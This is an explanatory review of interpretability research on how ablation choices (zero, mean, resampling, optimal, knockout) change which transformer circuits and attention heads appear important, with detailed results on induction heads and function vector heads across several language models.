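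Miller and colleagues repeated the comparison with an answer key based on resampling, and all three methods recovered the true circuit perfectly, both in this model and in a second compiled model that reverses a list. The researchers had also changed two of the methods to ablate edges instead of nodes, which could account for part of their improvement. ACDC already ablated edges, so this change can't explain its improvement.

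### Does a clear question settle the choice?

Miller and colleagues concluded that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. For X-Proportion, a researcher must decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. If it is, the zero-ablation circuit is correct, and otherwise the resampling circuit is. Miller and colleagues also warned that researchers who grade automatic searches against published circuits may be measuring a mismatch between ablations.

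In an online discussion of the work, a reader replied that researchers who state their question clearly enough can tell which ablation is right. For example, someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. Both sides agree that each ablation answers a particular question, so the reply differs mostly in emphasising that researchers are responsible for stating theirs.

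The reply works well when comparing zero ablation with the other methods, but less well when comparing mean ablation with resampling. Both of these keep what is constant and aim to remove what varies, so a researcher who only wants to know which parts carry the varying information could reasonably use either. Miller and colleagues say that beyond matching the components and positions to the circuit's description, there is often no clearly correct method. The reader suggested that mean ablation is only a faster way to approximate averaging over many resampled inputs. The counterargument was that a resampled input pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer, while a mean does not.

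### The sports-players circuit

That push is easy to see in a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays, found in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A typical prompt contains one example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, and the model then has to name Phil Simms's sport. The score is the share of prompts on which the correct sport has the highest logit among football, basketball and baseball.

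When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it scored about 33%, which is chance with three options. When they resampled the whole model, it scored 0%, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the model answered for that athlete instead.

They found the same problem when they kept the circuit intact and ablated everything outside it. The score fell to 0% under resampling, far below the score under mean ablation. In this test, the circuit supplies the right sport while the rest of the model supplies a wrong one. The wrong sport outscored the right one on every prompt, though the metric doesn't measure by how much.

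The gap between mean ablation and resampling comes from the misleading information that resampling inserts, which Li and Janson call spoofing. A constant contribution can't explain the gap, since both methods preserve that contribution.

Miller and colleagues don't consider the original finding refuted, because the original study was meant to locate where the model recalls the sport, not every part it needs to give the answer. Although the evidence that these components are sufficient did not hold up, the evidence that they are necessary did, because ablating them destroyed performance under both methods.

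### The docstring circuit and its induction head

A second circuit includes an induction head, so it bears more directly on which findings are stable. It comes from a four-layer attention-only model that completes docstrings, the descriptions programmers write inside Python functions. Suppose a function's arguments include "file", "run" and "client", in that order. The docstring has one line for "file" and one for "run", each beginning with ":param", and the model must now fill in the name on the third line. The researchers who found the circuit describe it as follows:

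1. In the list of arguments, two heads in turn carry the identity of "run" forwards, first to the comma after it and then to "client".
2. In the docstring, an induction head at the final "param" attends to the token that followed the previous "param", which is "run", and copies its identity to the current position.
3. Two heads in the last layer use this to find the argument that came after "run" in the list, and copy "client" to the output.

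In the original test, this circuit's discoverers resampled the heads outside it. The circuit performed about as well as the full model, giving the right answer on 58% of prompts compared with the full model's 56%.

However, they had described the circuit as a set of edges and tested it by ablating nodes. A node test keeps every connection between the included heads, even those that aren't in the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resampling. They say the discoverers might have trusted their circuit significantly less if they had tested edges with resampling, and more if they had used mean ablation.

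Again, a constant contribution can't explain the difference between mean ablation and resampling. The replacement prompts had the same layout but different argument names, so a likely cause is that the resampled edges promoted names from another function.

Limiting the circuit to particular token positions also changed its score a lot. Miller and colleagues took the low scores as a sign that the circuit performs important computation at positions its description leaves out. It is somewhat unclear which positions the original description included because it left some unspecified, according to *Docstring official*, a page of documentation for their code. In those cases, the code includes every position between "file" in the list of arguments and the final "param".

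These tests score the circuit as a whole and don't rank its heads, so they don't show whether the induction head stayed important when the ablation changed. The direct evidence for the head comes from its attention pattern and from its discoverers' resampling experiments, in which replacing its output at the final "param" had a large effect. The discoverers didn't repeat those experiments with zero or mean ablation. The head also does the first part of the forwarding in step 1, as well as the induction in step 2. Removing it from the whole text would disrupt both, so a large effect wouldn't necessarily show that induction was important.

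The best-known unstable circuit is the one for identifying indirect objects. Its original score was 87%, but some other combinations of choices gave scores below 0% or above 100%.

### Noise or a similar prompt

Zhang and Nanda had looked at individual heads a year earlier, including two induction heads in the indirect-object circuit. In their restoration experiments on GPT-2 small, they counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They altered the prompt in two ways, either swapping the repeated name for the other name in the sentence or adding random noise to its embedding. They also tried three metrics, which gave six settings:

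| Alteration | Metric | Heads that steer attention from the repeated name | Heads that oppose the right name | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Probability | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise | Probability | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Swapped name | KL divergence | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
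| Noise | KL divergence | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The induction heads are the only group here whose count is the same in all six settings. This is modest evidence of stability, because the counts don't show whether it was the same head each time, and every setting restored heads instead of removing them.

Any part of a head's output that is the same on both prompts cancels out, so a constant contribution can't explain why the other counts vary. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise breaks the model's usual mechanism, and found some evidence for this in the name movers, the heads that copy the answer to the output. On normal prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they behaved the same way, with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, they split their attention between the names, 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

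The damage also limited how much of the logit difference could be restored. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, restoring the heads that guide the name movers gave 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. A researcher using noise would underestimate the effect of those heads.

Swapping a different word can also change which heads an experiment finds, which should be expected because the experiment then traces different information. Altering the repeated name at its second mention misses most of the name movers. When Zhang and Nanda instead altered the first mention of each name, almost every technique found all three.

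The choice of metric made a bigger difference in a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP blocks at different tokens of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower", and compared the total effect at its last token with the total at its middle tokens. With noise, the last token had the larger effect when they measured probability (a ratio of 1.74), but the middle tokens did when they measured logit difference (0.77). With swapped subjects, the last token had the larger effect on both metrics, but the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference.

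### Optimal ablation and circuits found by hand

Li and Janson also compared how each ablation method ranks the heads and MLP blocks on the indirect-object task. They measured each ranking against the one obtained using closely matched prompts in which only the names differ. They consider this the best of the earlier methods when such prompts exist. Zero ablation agreed least, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Mean ablation and resampling both reached about 0.83, and optimal ablation reached 0.91.

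Constant contributions would produce this pattern, since zero ablation is the only one of these methods that removes a component's constant part entirely. But they can't explain why mean ablation does more harm than optimal ablation, since both replace the output with a constant. The average damage, measured by KL divergence, was 0.0405 for the mean and 0.0035 for the optimal constant. Li and Janson point out that the mean would be the best constant if the rest of the model were linear and the loss were a squared distance, but neither condition holds in GPT-2.

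Resampling has its own problem when prompts differ in layout. The indirect-object prompts use several sentence templates, so resampling may replace a head's output at a name with its output at a verb or comma in another sentence. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage on a second task, Greater-Than, in which the model completes a year and all the prompts share one template. A component's measured importance can therefore depend partly on how the researcher wrote the prompts.

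The choice also changes the verdict on whole circuits. For both tasks, researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand, and Li and Janson searched for better ones automatically:

| Ablation used outside the circuit | Reduction in damage on indirect objects | Reduction in damage on Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, same number of edges | 29% | 42% |
| Mean, resampling or matched prompts, fewer edges | 84–85% | 70–84% |

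Under the three older methods, a search could find circuits that were smaller than the hand-made ones and had a small fraction of the damage, which makes the hand-made circuits look poor. The hand-made circuits look close to the best possible for their size under optimal ablation. Li and Janson argue that this second result is more believable, because people built the circuits from a detailed study of the mechanism. They also argue that spoofing inflated the damage under the older methods.

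That is plausible, but optimal ablation is an easier test to pass. The fitted constants can't carry information about a particular prompt, but they can supply anything that all the prompts need, such as a higher probability of outputting a name. A circuit that only chooses between two names can then score well without the components that make the model output a name. As with X-Proportion, whether the score is fair depends on whether the task includes getting the model to output a name.

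### Zero against mean ablation in later models

A small experiment in 2026 produced a direct conflict between zero and mean ablation. It used Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features of which only a few are active at once. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The researcher removed heads from the same layer one at a time and recorded how the feature's activity changed:

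| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 appears to be the only source of the feature. Under mean ablation, removing head 3 slightly increases the feature's activity, and removing head 2 has the largest effect, also an increase. The researcher had written half a draft describing a one-head circuit before trying mean ablation.

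A constant contribution from each head fits these numbers well. If the effects add up, head 3's constant part adds 64% of the feature's normal activity and its varying part removes 7%, so zero ablation lowers the activity by 57%. Head 2's constant part adds 14% and its varying part removes 14%, so zero ablation has no net effect. But the effects may not add up, because an MLP block and the autoencoder come between the heads and the feature. The researcher's own explanation was that outputs of exactly zero never occurred in training, so zero ablation had unpredictable effects on the model.

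The reference set may matter too. The researcher averaged over the test texts, which all contained a repeat, so the average could preserve any signal from head 3 that something has been repeated and keep the feature active. Averaging over texts without repeats would help check this.

The two methods did agree about another feature in the same layer, which responded to parallel or repeated phrasing. With both methods, removing head 6 lowered the feature's activity by about 30%. Of the heads in that layer, head 6 also had the largest effect on the model's ability to complete repeated text. The experiment covered one layer of one model, so it is better evidence that such conflicts can happen than that they are common.

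Park and colleagues ran into a milder version of the problem in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They tested whether heads that became active during reasoning training mattered more than heads the model already used. In a pilot on AMC, a set of math competition problems, they mean-ablated five heads of each kind. Ablating either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the pilot didn't show which kind mattered more.

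The main study used zero ablation, partly because of this result. On the same benchmark, zero-ablating the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, while zero-ablating the older heads lowered it to 53.0. The two scores differ somewhat, but in the opposite direction from what one would expect if the reasoning heads mattered more.

If the older heads make larger constant contributions, that could explain why only zero ablation separates the groups. However, the two experiments had different starting scores and may have used different heads, so the comparison is loose. Park and colleagues give another reason to distrust the pilot. Their prompts vary so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that they couldn't construct a good reference set. A mean over such varied text may be unlike anything a head normally produces, and substituting it could do similar harm whichever heads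 are ablated. A matched random control would have shown how much of the ten-point fall was this kind of harm.

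## 2024–2026: induction heads in larger models under several ablations

Miller and colleagues' tests left open whether the docstring circuit's induction head stays important when the ablation changes. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested the same question in two much larger models in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They chose heads by induction score and disabled the same heads in three ways, and few-shot accuracy fell sharply each time. Later studies mostly found effects in the same direction in other model families, but they differ widely on how many heads are responsible for the behaviour and how much of it depends on them.

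### The same heads under three ablations

Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They computed induction scores on repeated random tokens, much as Olsson and colleagues had. In Llama, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest scores reached 0.98. They disabled the 1% of heads with the highest scores, or about 10 in Llama and 23 in InternLM, and then the top 3%.

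The main tasks were puzzles that a model can hardly solve from its training data alone. In Repetition, the prompt lists labeled four-letter sequences, and the model has to label a new one. The label is "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters are random. Other puzzles used different letter patterns or pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Without examples, both models were close to chance (50% for two labels).

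For mean ablation, the researchers averaged each head's output over 500 long samples of general English. These samples contained no puzzles, so the average couldn't preserve anything specific to the puzzle format. For attention knockout, they blocked the heads' attention to the tokens that induction would select. In the letter puzzles, for example, the colon after the new sequence could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons.

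These are the accuracies on Repetition with ten examples in the prompt:

| Intervention | Llama, 1% of heads | Llama, 3% | InternLM, 1% | InternLM, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 91.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Mean ablation | 59.7% | 51.5% | 73.4% | 72.5% |
| Zero ablation | 59.5% | 54.3% | 73.2% | 68.7% |
| Attention knockout | 65.3% | 58.7% | 72.1% | 61.2% |
| Mean ablation of random heads | 85.9% | 79.7% | 86.9% | 84.1% |
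| Zero ablation of random heads | 90.3% | 91.2% | 87.8% | 84.1% |

Llama scored 91.3%, which is 41.3 points above chance. Removing about ten induction heads reduced that margin by 77% under either mean or zero ablation, and by 63% under knockout. Mean ablation of random heads reduced it by 13%.

The two random controls differ in how the heads were chosen. For mean ablation, the researchers chose as many random heads in each layer as there were ablated induction heads. For zero ablation, they chose random heads from any layer except the last. If the layers that contain induction heads matter more in general, this second control underestimates the damage from removing any heads in those layers. They reported no knockout of random heads. The layer-matched control is therefore the most informative, and in Llama, ablating the induction heads had about six times the effect of ablating the layer-matched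 random heads.

When 1% of heads were ablated, zero and mean ablation gave accuracies within two percentage points of each other on every two-label puzzle in both models. Only zero ablation removes the heads' average output, so that output contributes little to the answers, unlike in the Gemma experiment, where the two methods identified different heads.

The agreement weakened when the researchers removed more heads. On one word-pair puzzle with ten examples, accuracy after removing 3% of Llama's heads was 69.4% under mean ablation and 79.2% under zero ablation, although zero ablation is usually more disruptive. Perhaps the averages from general English, added up over some thirty heads, distorted the input to later layers. In InternLM, zero ablation of 3% of heads was usually slightly more harmful than mean ablation.

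Effect sizes also depended on how many examples the prompt contained. On the same word-pair puzzle, removing 1% of Llama's heads lowered the score by 11 points with five examples but only 3 with ten. The intact model scored 99.4% with ten examples, so it probably favored the correct answer by a comfortable margin on most questions. On Repetition, removing heads lowered the score more with ten examples than with five. The intact model scored only 67.3% with five examples, so its score had little room to fall.

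### What the knockout adds

Knockout removes only the attention that fits the induction pattern, so it can show how much that attention matters to a head's effect. In Llama, knockout of 1% of heads lowered performance on most puzzles about as much as full ablation did. This supports the claim that the heads matter because of where they attend, rather than because of some unrelated function.

In InternLM, knockout did more damage than removing the heads entirely, by up to 4.1 points at 1% of heads and up to 11.3 points at 3%. This may be because knockout leaves the rest of the head in place and rescales the remaining attention weights so that they still add up to 100%. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on earlier labels, 15% on a marker at the start of the text and 5% on other letters. After knockout blocks the labels, the head puts 75% of its attention on the marker and 25% on the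 other letters, so it copies five times as much from those letters as before. This may send later layers a misleading signal, so knockout can involve spoofing too.

The knockout doesn't show where the model recognises the pattern. An induction head that only matched the colon would attend to every earlier label, whether "Foo" or "Bar", and the prompts contained a balanced mix of both. To answer correctly, the model must also work out which labels belong to sequences like the new one. Crosbie and Shutova found that, in Llama's highest-scoring head on a word-pair puzzle, attention from the last colon went mostly to the correct label. The head may do some of this selection itself, or earlier layers may do it and pass on the result.

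### Ordinary classification tasks

Crosbie and Shutova also tested everyday language tasks, where a model can do fairly well without examples. They measured how much ten examples improved accuracy and how much of that improvement each ablation removed. When Llama judged whether a sentence expressed an opinion, the examples raised its accuracy from 52.6% to 74.7%. Mean ablation of 1% of heads reduced this improvement by 64%, compared with 12% for random heads.

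Such percentages can mislead when the improvement is small. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, examples improved accuracy by only 2.2 points. The same ablation removed 113% of that improvement, so the examples then lowered accuracy slightly. On a hate-speech task, removing random heads reduced the improvement more than removing induction heads did.

The effect was clearer when the researchers replaced meaningful labels with "Foo" and "Bar", so that the model had to learn from the examples what each label meant. On film reviews, Llama's accuracy then fell from 94.0% to 70.7% under mean ablation and to 72.8% under zero ablation. InternLM's fell only from 94.1% to 93.4% and 93.6%, respectively. But when InternLM had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 61.7% and 62.9%. In these cases, the size of the drop depended much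 more on the model and the task than on the type of ablation.

These results show that removing the selected heads lowers few-shot accuracy, but some of the drop may come from removing heads that also act as function vector heads, which encode the task the examples demonstrate.

### Serial recall in four model families

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues at Indiana University used a test closer to the original definition of induction. They studied Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with and without instruction tuning. They showed each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle of the list. They measured the probability the model gave to the word that had originally followed it. Averaging over 5,000 random orders cancelled out the effect of words that naturally go together.

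The researchers ranked the heads by induction score and removed up to 300. The random heads for comparison came from outside the top 300, with no matching by layer. For the versions without instruction tuning, these are the probabilities of the next word in the list:

| Model | Intact | 100 induction heads zeroed | 100 random heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
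| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

Removing induction heads lowered the probability of the next word in the list in all four models, but barely in Llama, which had only slightly favoured that word. Before instruction tuning, Mistral was more likely to repeat the last word than to continue the list. After tuning, it favoured the next word, and removing 100 induction heads left that word with a probability of 1.4%, compared with 6.9% after removing 100 random heads.

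Removing random heads, as a control, made the next word more likely in all but one model, which fits the researchers' suggestion that some other heads work against induction. In Gemma without instruction tuning, removing 100 random heads did almost as much damage as removing 100 induction heads. With 20 heads removed, the random set did slightly more damage, leaving 4.8% compared with 5.3%. With 30 removed, the induction heads mattered more, with 0.2% left compared with 2.2% after random removal. The evidence for a specific dependence on induction heads was weakest in Gemma, which had the strongest recall of the four models.

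Bajaj and colleagues also ran what they called mean ablation, but it differs from the usual kind. They set each head's attention scores to their mean, so that the head attended equally to every available position. Its output at position i became

h_i = (1/i) Σ_j W_O W_V x_j

where the sum covers all positions up to i. Unlike ordinary mean ablation, this leaves the head copying an average of the current text, though it no longer singles out any part of it.

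This ablation also reduced the preference for the next word, but less than zero ablation did. The heads' remaining output may explain the difference. An induction head that attends equally to all 500 words will slightly raise the logits of all of them, so it may still favour the next word over words outside the list, though no longer over the other words in it.

A second experiment tested actual recall. The prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each list followed by a copy, and the model had to copy a new list. Mistral and Gemma didn't learn the task reliably, so Bajaj and colleagues tested only Llama and Qwen. They measured how often the model followed a recalled letter with the next letter in the list.

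| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads zeroed | 50 random heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Qwen | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Removing 50 induction heads hurt all four models more than removing 50 random heads. Results were less consistent with other numbers of heads. With 25 removed, Llama without instruction tuning scored slightly lower after losing random heads (0.46) than after losing induction heads (0.54). With 100 removed, the instruction-tuned Qwen scored zero after losing random heads and 0.25 after losing induction heads. Removing so many heads may damage a model so badly that the comparison is no longer very informative about induction.

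The induction scores are another reason for caution. In Crosbie and Shutova's study, only about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B reached 0.3, but Bajaj and colleagues report an average score of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, with little variation between heads. The scores ought to be much closer, since the models are closely related and the definitions are nearly the same. Ranking heads with nearly equal scores may also do little to separate induction heads from others, which could partly explain the weak results in Llama.

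### When no single head seems necessary

Most of the results above come from removing many heads at once. When Bajaj and colleagues removed only one induction head in the letter-copying task, recall barely changed. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, showed why removing heads one at a time can make them look unimportant. They trained a small two-layer, attention-only transformer. Each training example showed two handwritten characters, each with a label, then repeated one character, and the model had to supply its label. Labels changed at random between examples, so the model couldn't memorise them.

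All eight heads in the second layer learned some induction, and the model reached 99.99% accuracy. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Removing any other head made almost no difference, so these removals alone would make seven of the eight heads look useless.

Singh and colleagues then reversed the test by switching off every head in the second layer except one. The strongest head alone gave about 98% accuracy, roughly the same as the other seven together, and several of the weaker heads also did well on their own. Heads that were better at attending to the right label gave higher accuracy alone.

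Simple addition can produce this pattern, without any head changing its behaviour to make up for a missing one. Suppose the strongest head adds 5 to the logit difference between the right and wrong labels, and each of the others adds 0.7. The intact model has a logit difference of 9.9, which falls to 4.9 without the strongest head and to 5 with only the strongest head. All three margins are large, so accuracy stays high. Even a weak head alone puts the right label ahead by 0.7.

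This differs from the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit, which become more active when researchers remove the main ones. Logit difference could distinguish the two cases even if accuracy were the same in both. Removing the strongest head in the example would lower the logit difference by the full 5, whereas with a backup head the drop would be smaller.

When the researchers trained new models with only one head active in the second layer, each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, but more slowly than all eight together. The first layer also had redundant heads, since each of its three previous-token heads could make at least one of the strongest induction heads perform above chance. These results show that redundancy can arise without any training method designed to encourage it, though the model is too small to show how common redundancy is in language models.

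### Two heads or eleven

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested how many heads a researcher must remove to eliminate a behaviour that several heads may produce together. The test used 2,000 sequences of mostly filler text. In each, a random token A appears once, followed by a random token B, and the sequence ends with A again. The model is right if it ranks B as the most likely next token. Xu measured how strongly each head attended to B compared with other positions, then zeroed every head above a cut-off and gradually lowered the cut-off to include more heads.

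Xu reports accuracies as percentages, but the numbers of correct answers are easier to interpret:

| Model | Correct out of 2,000, intact | Heads removed | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 6 | 1 |
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 11 | 0 |
| Pythia 410M | 74 | 3 | 17 |
| Pythia 410M | 74 | 8 | 2 |
| Pythia 410M | 74 | 11 | 0 |

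OLMo 1B needed only two heads for nearly all its correct answers. In Pythia 1B, removing three heads eliminated 94% of its correct answers, and removing six eliminated 99%. The smaller Pythia 410M spread the behaviour across more heads than OLMo 1B, so the number of heads involved doesn't simply grow with model size.

These percentages are based on very few successes, because the intact models were right only 1% to 5% of the time. The result for OLMo 1B is based on 20 correct answers. The test is hard because a single earlier occurrence of A is weak evidence that B will follow again. Losing only part of a head's effect on the logits could turn most of these narrow successes into failures.

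Removing random heads from the same layers usually didn't reduce accuracy in Pythia 1B or OLMo 1B. But in OLMoE, removing a random set lowered accuracy from 4.8% to 1.3%, perhaps because those layers contain many other heads that contribute to induction. When Xu removed nine random sets matched to the larger group of 11 heads in Pythia 1B, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. Further tests didn't explain why some random removals raised accuracy so much. A single random set would have been a poor control, because the choice of set could have changed the conclusion.

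Two other experiments support the importance of the selected heads. In OLMoE, removing the four induction heads also hurt predictions of repeated tokens in ordinary web text, several times more than removing random heads from the same layers. When Xu removed eight or nine previous-token heads instead, accuracy on the original test fell to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and to 0.3% in OLMoE, so these heads were also necessary, at least as a group. In Pythia 1B, they didn't overlap with the induction heads, so the result fits the two-step mechanism found in small models.

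### The top five heads in six models

Wang (2026, not the Wang who led the indirect-object study), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested models on a copying task that they do well. Each text was 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Wang measured the repetition gain, which is the average loss on the original tokens minus the average loss on the copy. In each model, Wang mean-ablated the five heads with the highest induction scores, using averages over other texts of the same kind.

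| Model | Heads in total | Share of gain destroyed | Loss on second copy, intact | Loss on second copy, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 60.8% | 0.21 | 7.65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 4.7% | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 3.6% | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 144 | 63.7% | 0.42 | 9.11 |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 60.0% | 7.33 | 17.34 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 0.41 | 5.43 |

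Five heads are a smaller fraction of the total in a larger model, which may explain some of the variation. But Pythia 2.8B has the most heads and still lost 41.3% of its gain, far more than GPT-2 medium or large. The two GPT-2 models seem to have more redundancy among their induction heads or to spread the behaviour more evenly across heads.

The smallest percentages also understate the effect. In GPT-2 large, the repetition gain was about 12.3 nats, because random tokens are extremely hard to predict the first time. The ablation's effect was only 3.6% of that total, but the loss on the second copy rose from 0.24 to 0.59, so the geometric mean of the correct token's probability fell from about 79% to 55%.

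The result for GPT-Neo isn't good evidence either way, because ablating random sets of 32 heads removed between 63.5% and 97.1% of its gain, depending on how Wang chose them. One dimension of GPT-Neo's residual stream contains 43% of the variance, which may make the model unusually fragile. Wang treats this model as a caveat, and leaving it out narrows the range across models only slightly, to between 3.6% and 60.8%.

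### Redundancy in a larger group

Wang looked for other heads involved in induction by comparing the directions each head writes to in the residual stream with the directions later heads read from. Wang calls groups of strongly connected heads "communities". In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained the top five induction heads and a previous-token head that had the strongest key connection to each of them.

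| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Share of gain destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Top induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% |
| Rest of the community | 24 | 13.5% |
| Previous-token head and rest of the community | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

Random sets matched by size and layer had a median effect of 1.9% for the whole community and 0.5% for the five induction heads.

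The previous-token head is the clearest case of redundancy. Removing it alone reduced the gain by 1.9%, and removing the 24 other heads reduced it by 13.5%, but removing all 25 reduced it by 72.9%. One explanation is that some of the other heads can also supply information about the preceding token, so the induction heads keep working until both sources are gone. The experiment doesn't identify what those heads do, but it shows that a head can connect strongly to every induction head and still appear unimportant when removed alone.

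Wang also removed MLP neurons with strong connections to the five induction heads. In GPT-2 small, removing the top 100 reduced the gain by less than 1%, while removing the top 1,000 reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. In Pythia 160M, removing the top 1,000 reduced it by 37.1%, compared with 5.1% for matched random neurons. Induction in these models therefore depends partly on hundreds of MLP neurons, which a circuit made only of attention heads would omit.

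Removing the top five induction heads had much less effect on ordinary text, raising GPT-2 small's average loss by only 0.09 nats. Xu's and Wang's tests both measure copying, but Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tested an ability that shouldn't depend on copying. Ablating the induction circuit barely changed the word-form gap, a spelling-related measure, which stayed at 1.009 times its original size. These results make it less likely that removing induction heads just damages the model in general.

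### A control that contains the circuit

The community that Wang found in Pythia 2.8B contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, too many for a fair random control. A layer-matched control needs the same number of heads from each layer, drawn from outside the community, but the community includes more than half the heads in 17 of the model's layers. If it has 20 of the 32 heads in a layer, for instance, only 12 others are available, so 8 of the control heads must come from the community itself.

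Removing the control's 443 heads destroyed 90.5% of the repetition gain, nearly as much as the 97.1% destroyed by removing the community. But 222 of the control's heads came from the community, about half of it, so the control can't separate the effect of losing those heads from the effect of losing many heads in the same layers.

Wang therefore tried a second control, removing 443 heads drawn entirely from outside the community, without matching them by layer. This destroyed only 2.9% of the gain, which rules out that losing any 443 heads would stop the copying. The choice of layers may still matter, because the second control takes fewer heads from the layers where the community is concentrated.

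The problem affects the large community but not the five top induction heads, which leave plenty of other heads in each layer to draw a control from. More generally, a matched random control works only when the proposed circuit is small compared with the layers it occupies, because the control for a larger circuit either overlaps with it or comes from different layers.

### Two estimates for the same model

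Xu and Wang both tested Pythia 160M. Xu zeroed two heads, and accuracy fell from 4.7% to 0.05%, a relative drop of 99%. Wang mean-ablated five heads, including the same two, which reduced the repetition gain by 60%. Ablating more heads appears to have had a smaller effect.

The studies used different ablations, text and metrics, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap, though the text and metric could account for much of it. Xu's test gave the model one earlier pair of tokens and required it to rank the right answer first, which it rarely did even without ablation. In Wang's test, the model could match increasingly long stretches of text as the second copy went on, and the loss reflected partial success. Both studies found the same top two heads, which is a more stable result than either percentage.

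Which heads perform induction can change when a model is retrained. Xu trained six copies of a small model from different random seeds on a related retrieval task and found a different set of important heads in each, although one copy also relied on heads found in another. But in a single GPT-2-sized model, the same five heads passed the cut-off for induction before and after the training data changed from one collection of web text to another. As with the key frequencies in modular addition, different networks can learn the same type of mechanism using different components.

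The most stable finding is that heads attending to the token after an earlier match help models continue repeated text, and that removing enough of them usually hurts more than removing random heads. The number of heads that matter and their share of the behaviour vary between models and tests. Removing two heads can eliminate nearly every success on a hard test, while removing five can leave a model with redundant heads copying fairly well.

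## 2025–2026: a change of metric and the claim about in-context learning

The experiments in larger models mostly supported the narrow claim that induction heads help a model continue repeated text. Olsson and colleagues had also suggested that these heads account for most in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this broader claim in 12 language models and found that accuracy on tasks taught by examples depends mainly on a different kind of head. They reached a different conclusion from earlier researchers because they used another metric and separated two partly overlapping groups of heads. Changing the ablation method didn't change their result.

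### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two abilities. Olsson and colleagues used it for a model's ability to predict tokens better as a text goes on, which they measured by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Names and phrases recur in ordinary text, so copying can produce much of this improvement.

Most researchers now use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, which few-shot accuracy measures. A prompt might pair words with their opposites, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", and end with "early:". If the right answer, "late", doesn't appear in the prompt, a head that only copies earlier tokens can't produce it.

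### How to find a function vector head

Eric Todd and colleagues, and separately Roee Hendel and colleagues, had found that models form a compact internal representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. This representation is called a function vector. Researchers can extract it from the outputs of certain heads and add it to the model's residual stream on another prompt, and the model then performs the task without useful examples. To score a head on how much it contributes, Yin and Steinhardt followed Todd and colleagues' method:

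1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as opposites, and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in each prompt's examples, so that "hot" might go with "short" and the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

In symbols, where y is the correct answer:

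score = p(y | shuffled prompt, head set to its task average) − p(y | shuffled prompt)

If the probability of "late" rises from 2% to 7%, the head scores 0.05 on that prompt. Its final score is the average over many prompts and tasks, and the highest-scoring heads are function vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt tested whether these heads carry information about the task. They summed the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the model. In most models, this recovered most of the accuracy lost by shuffling the answers, but it failed in Pythia 2.8B.

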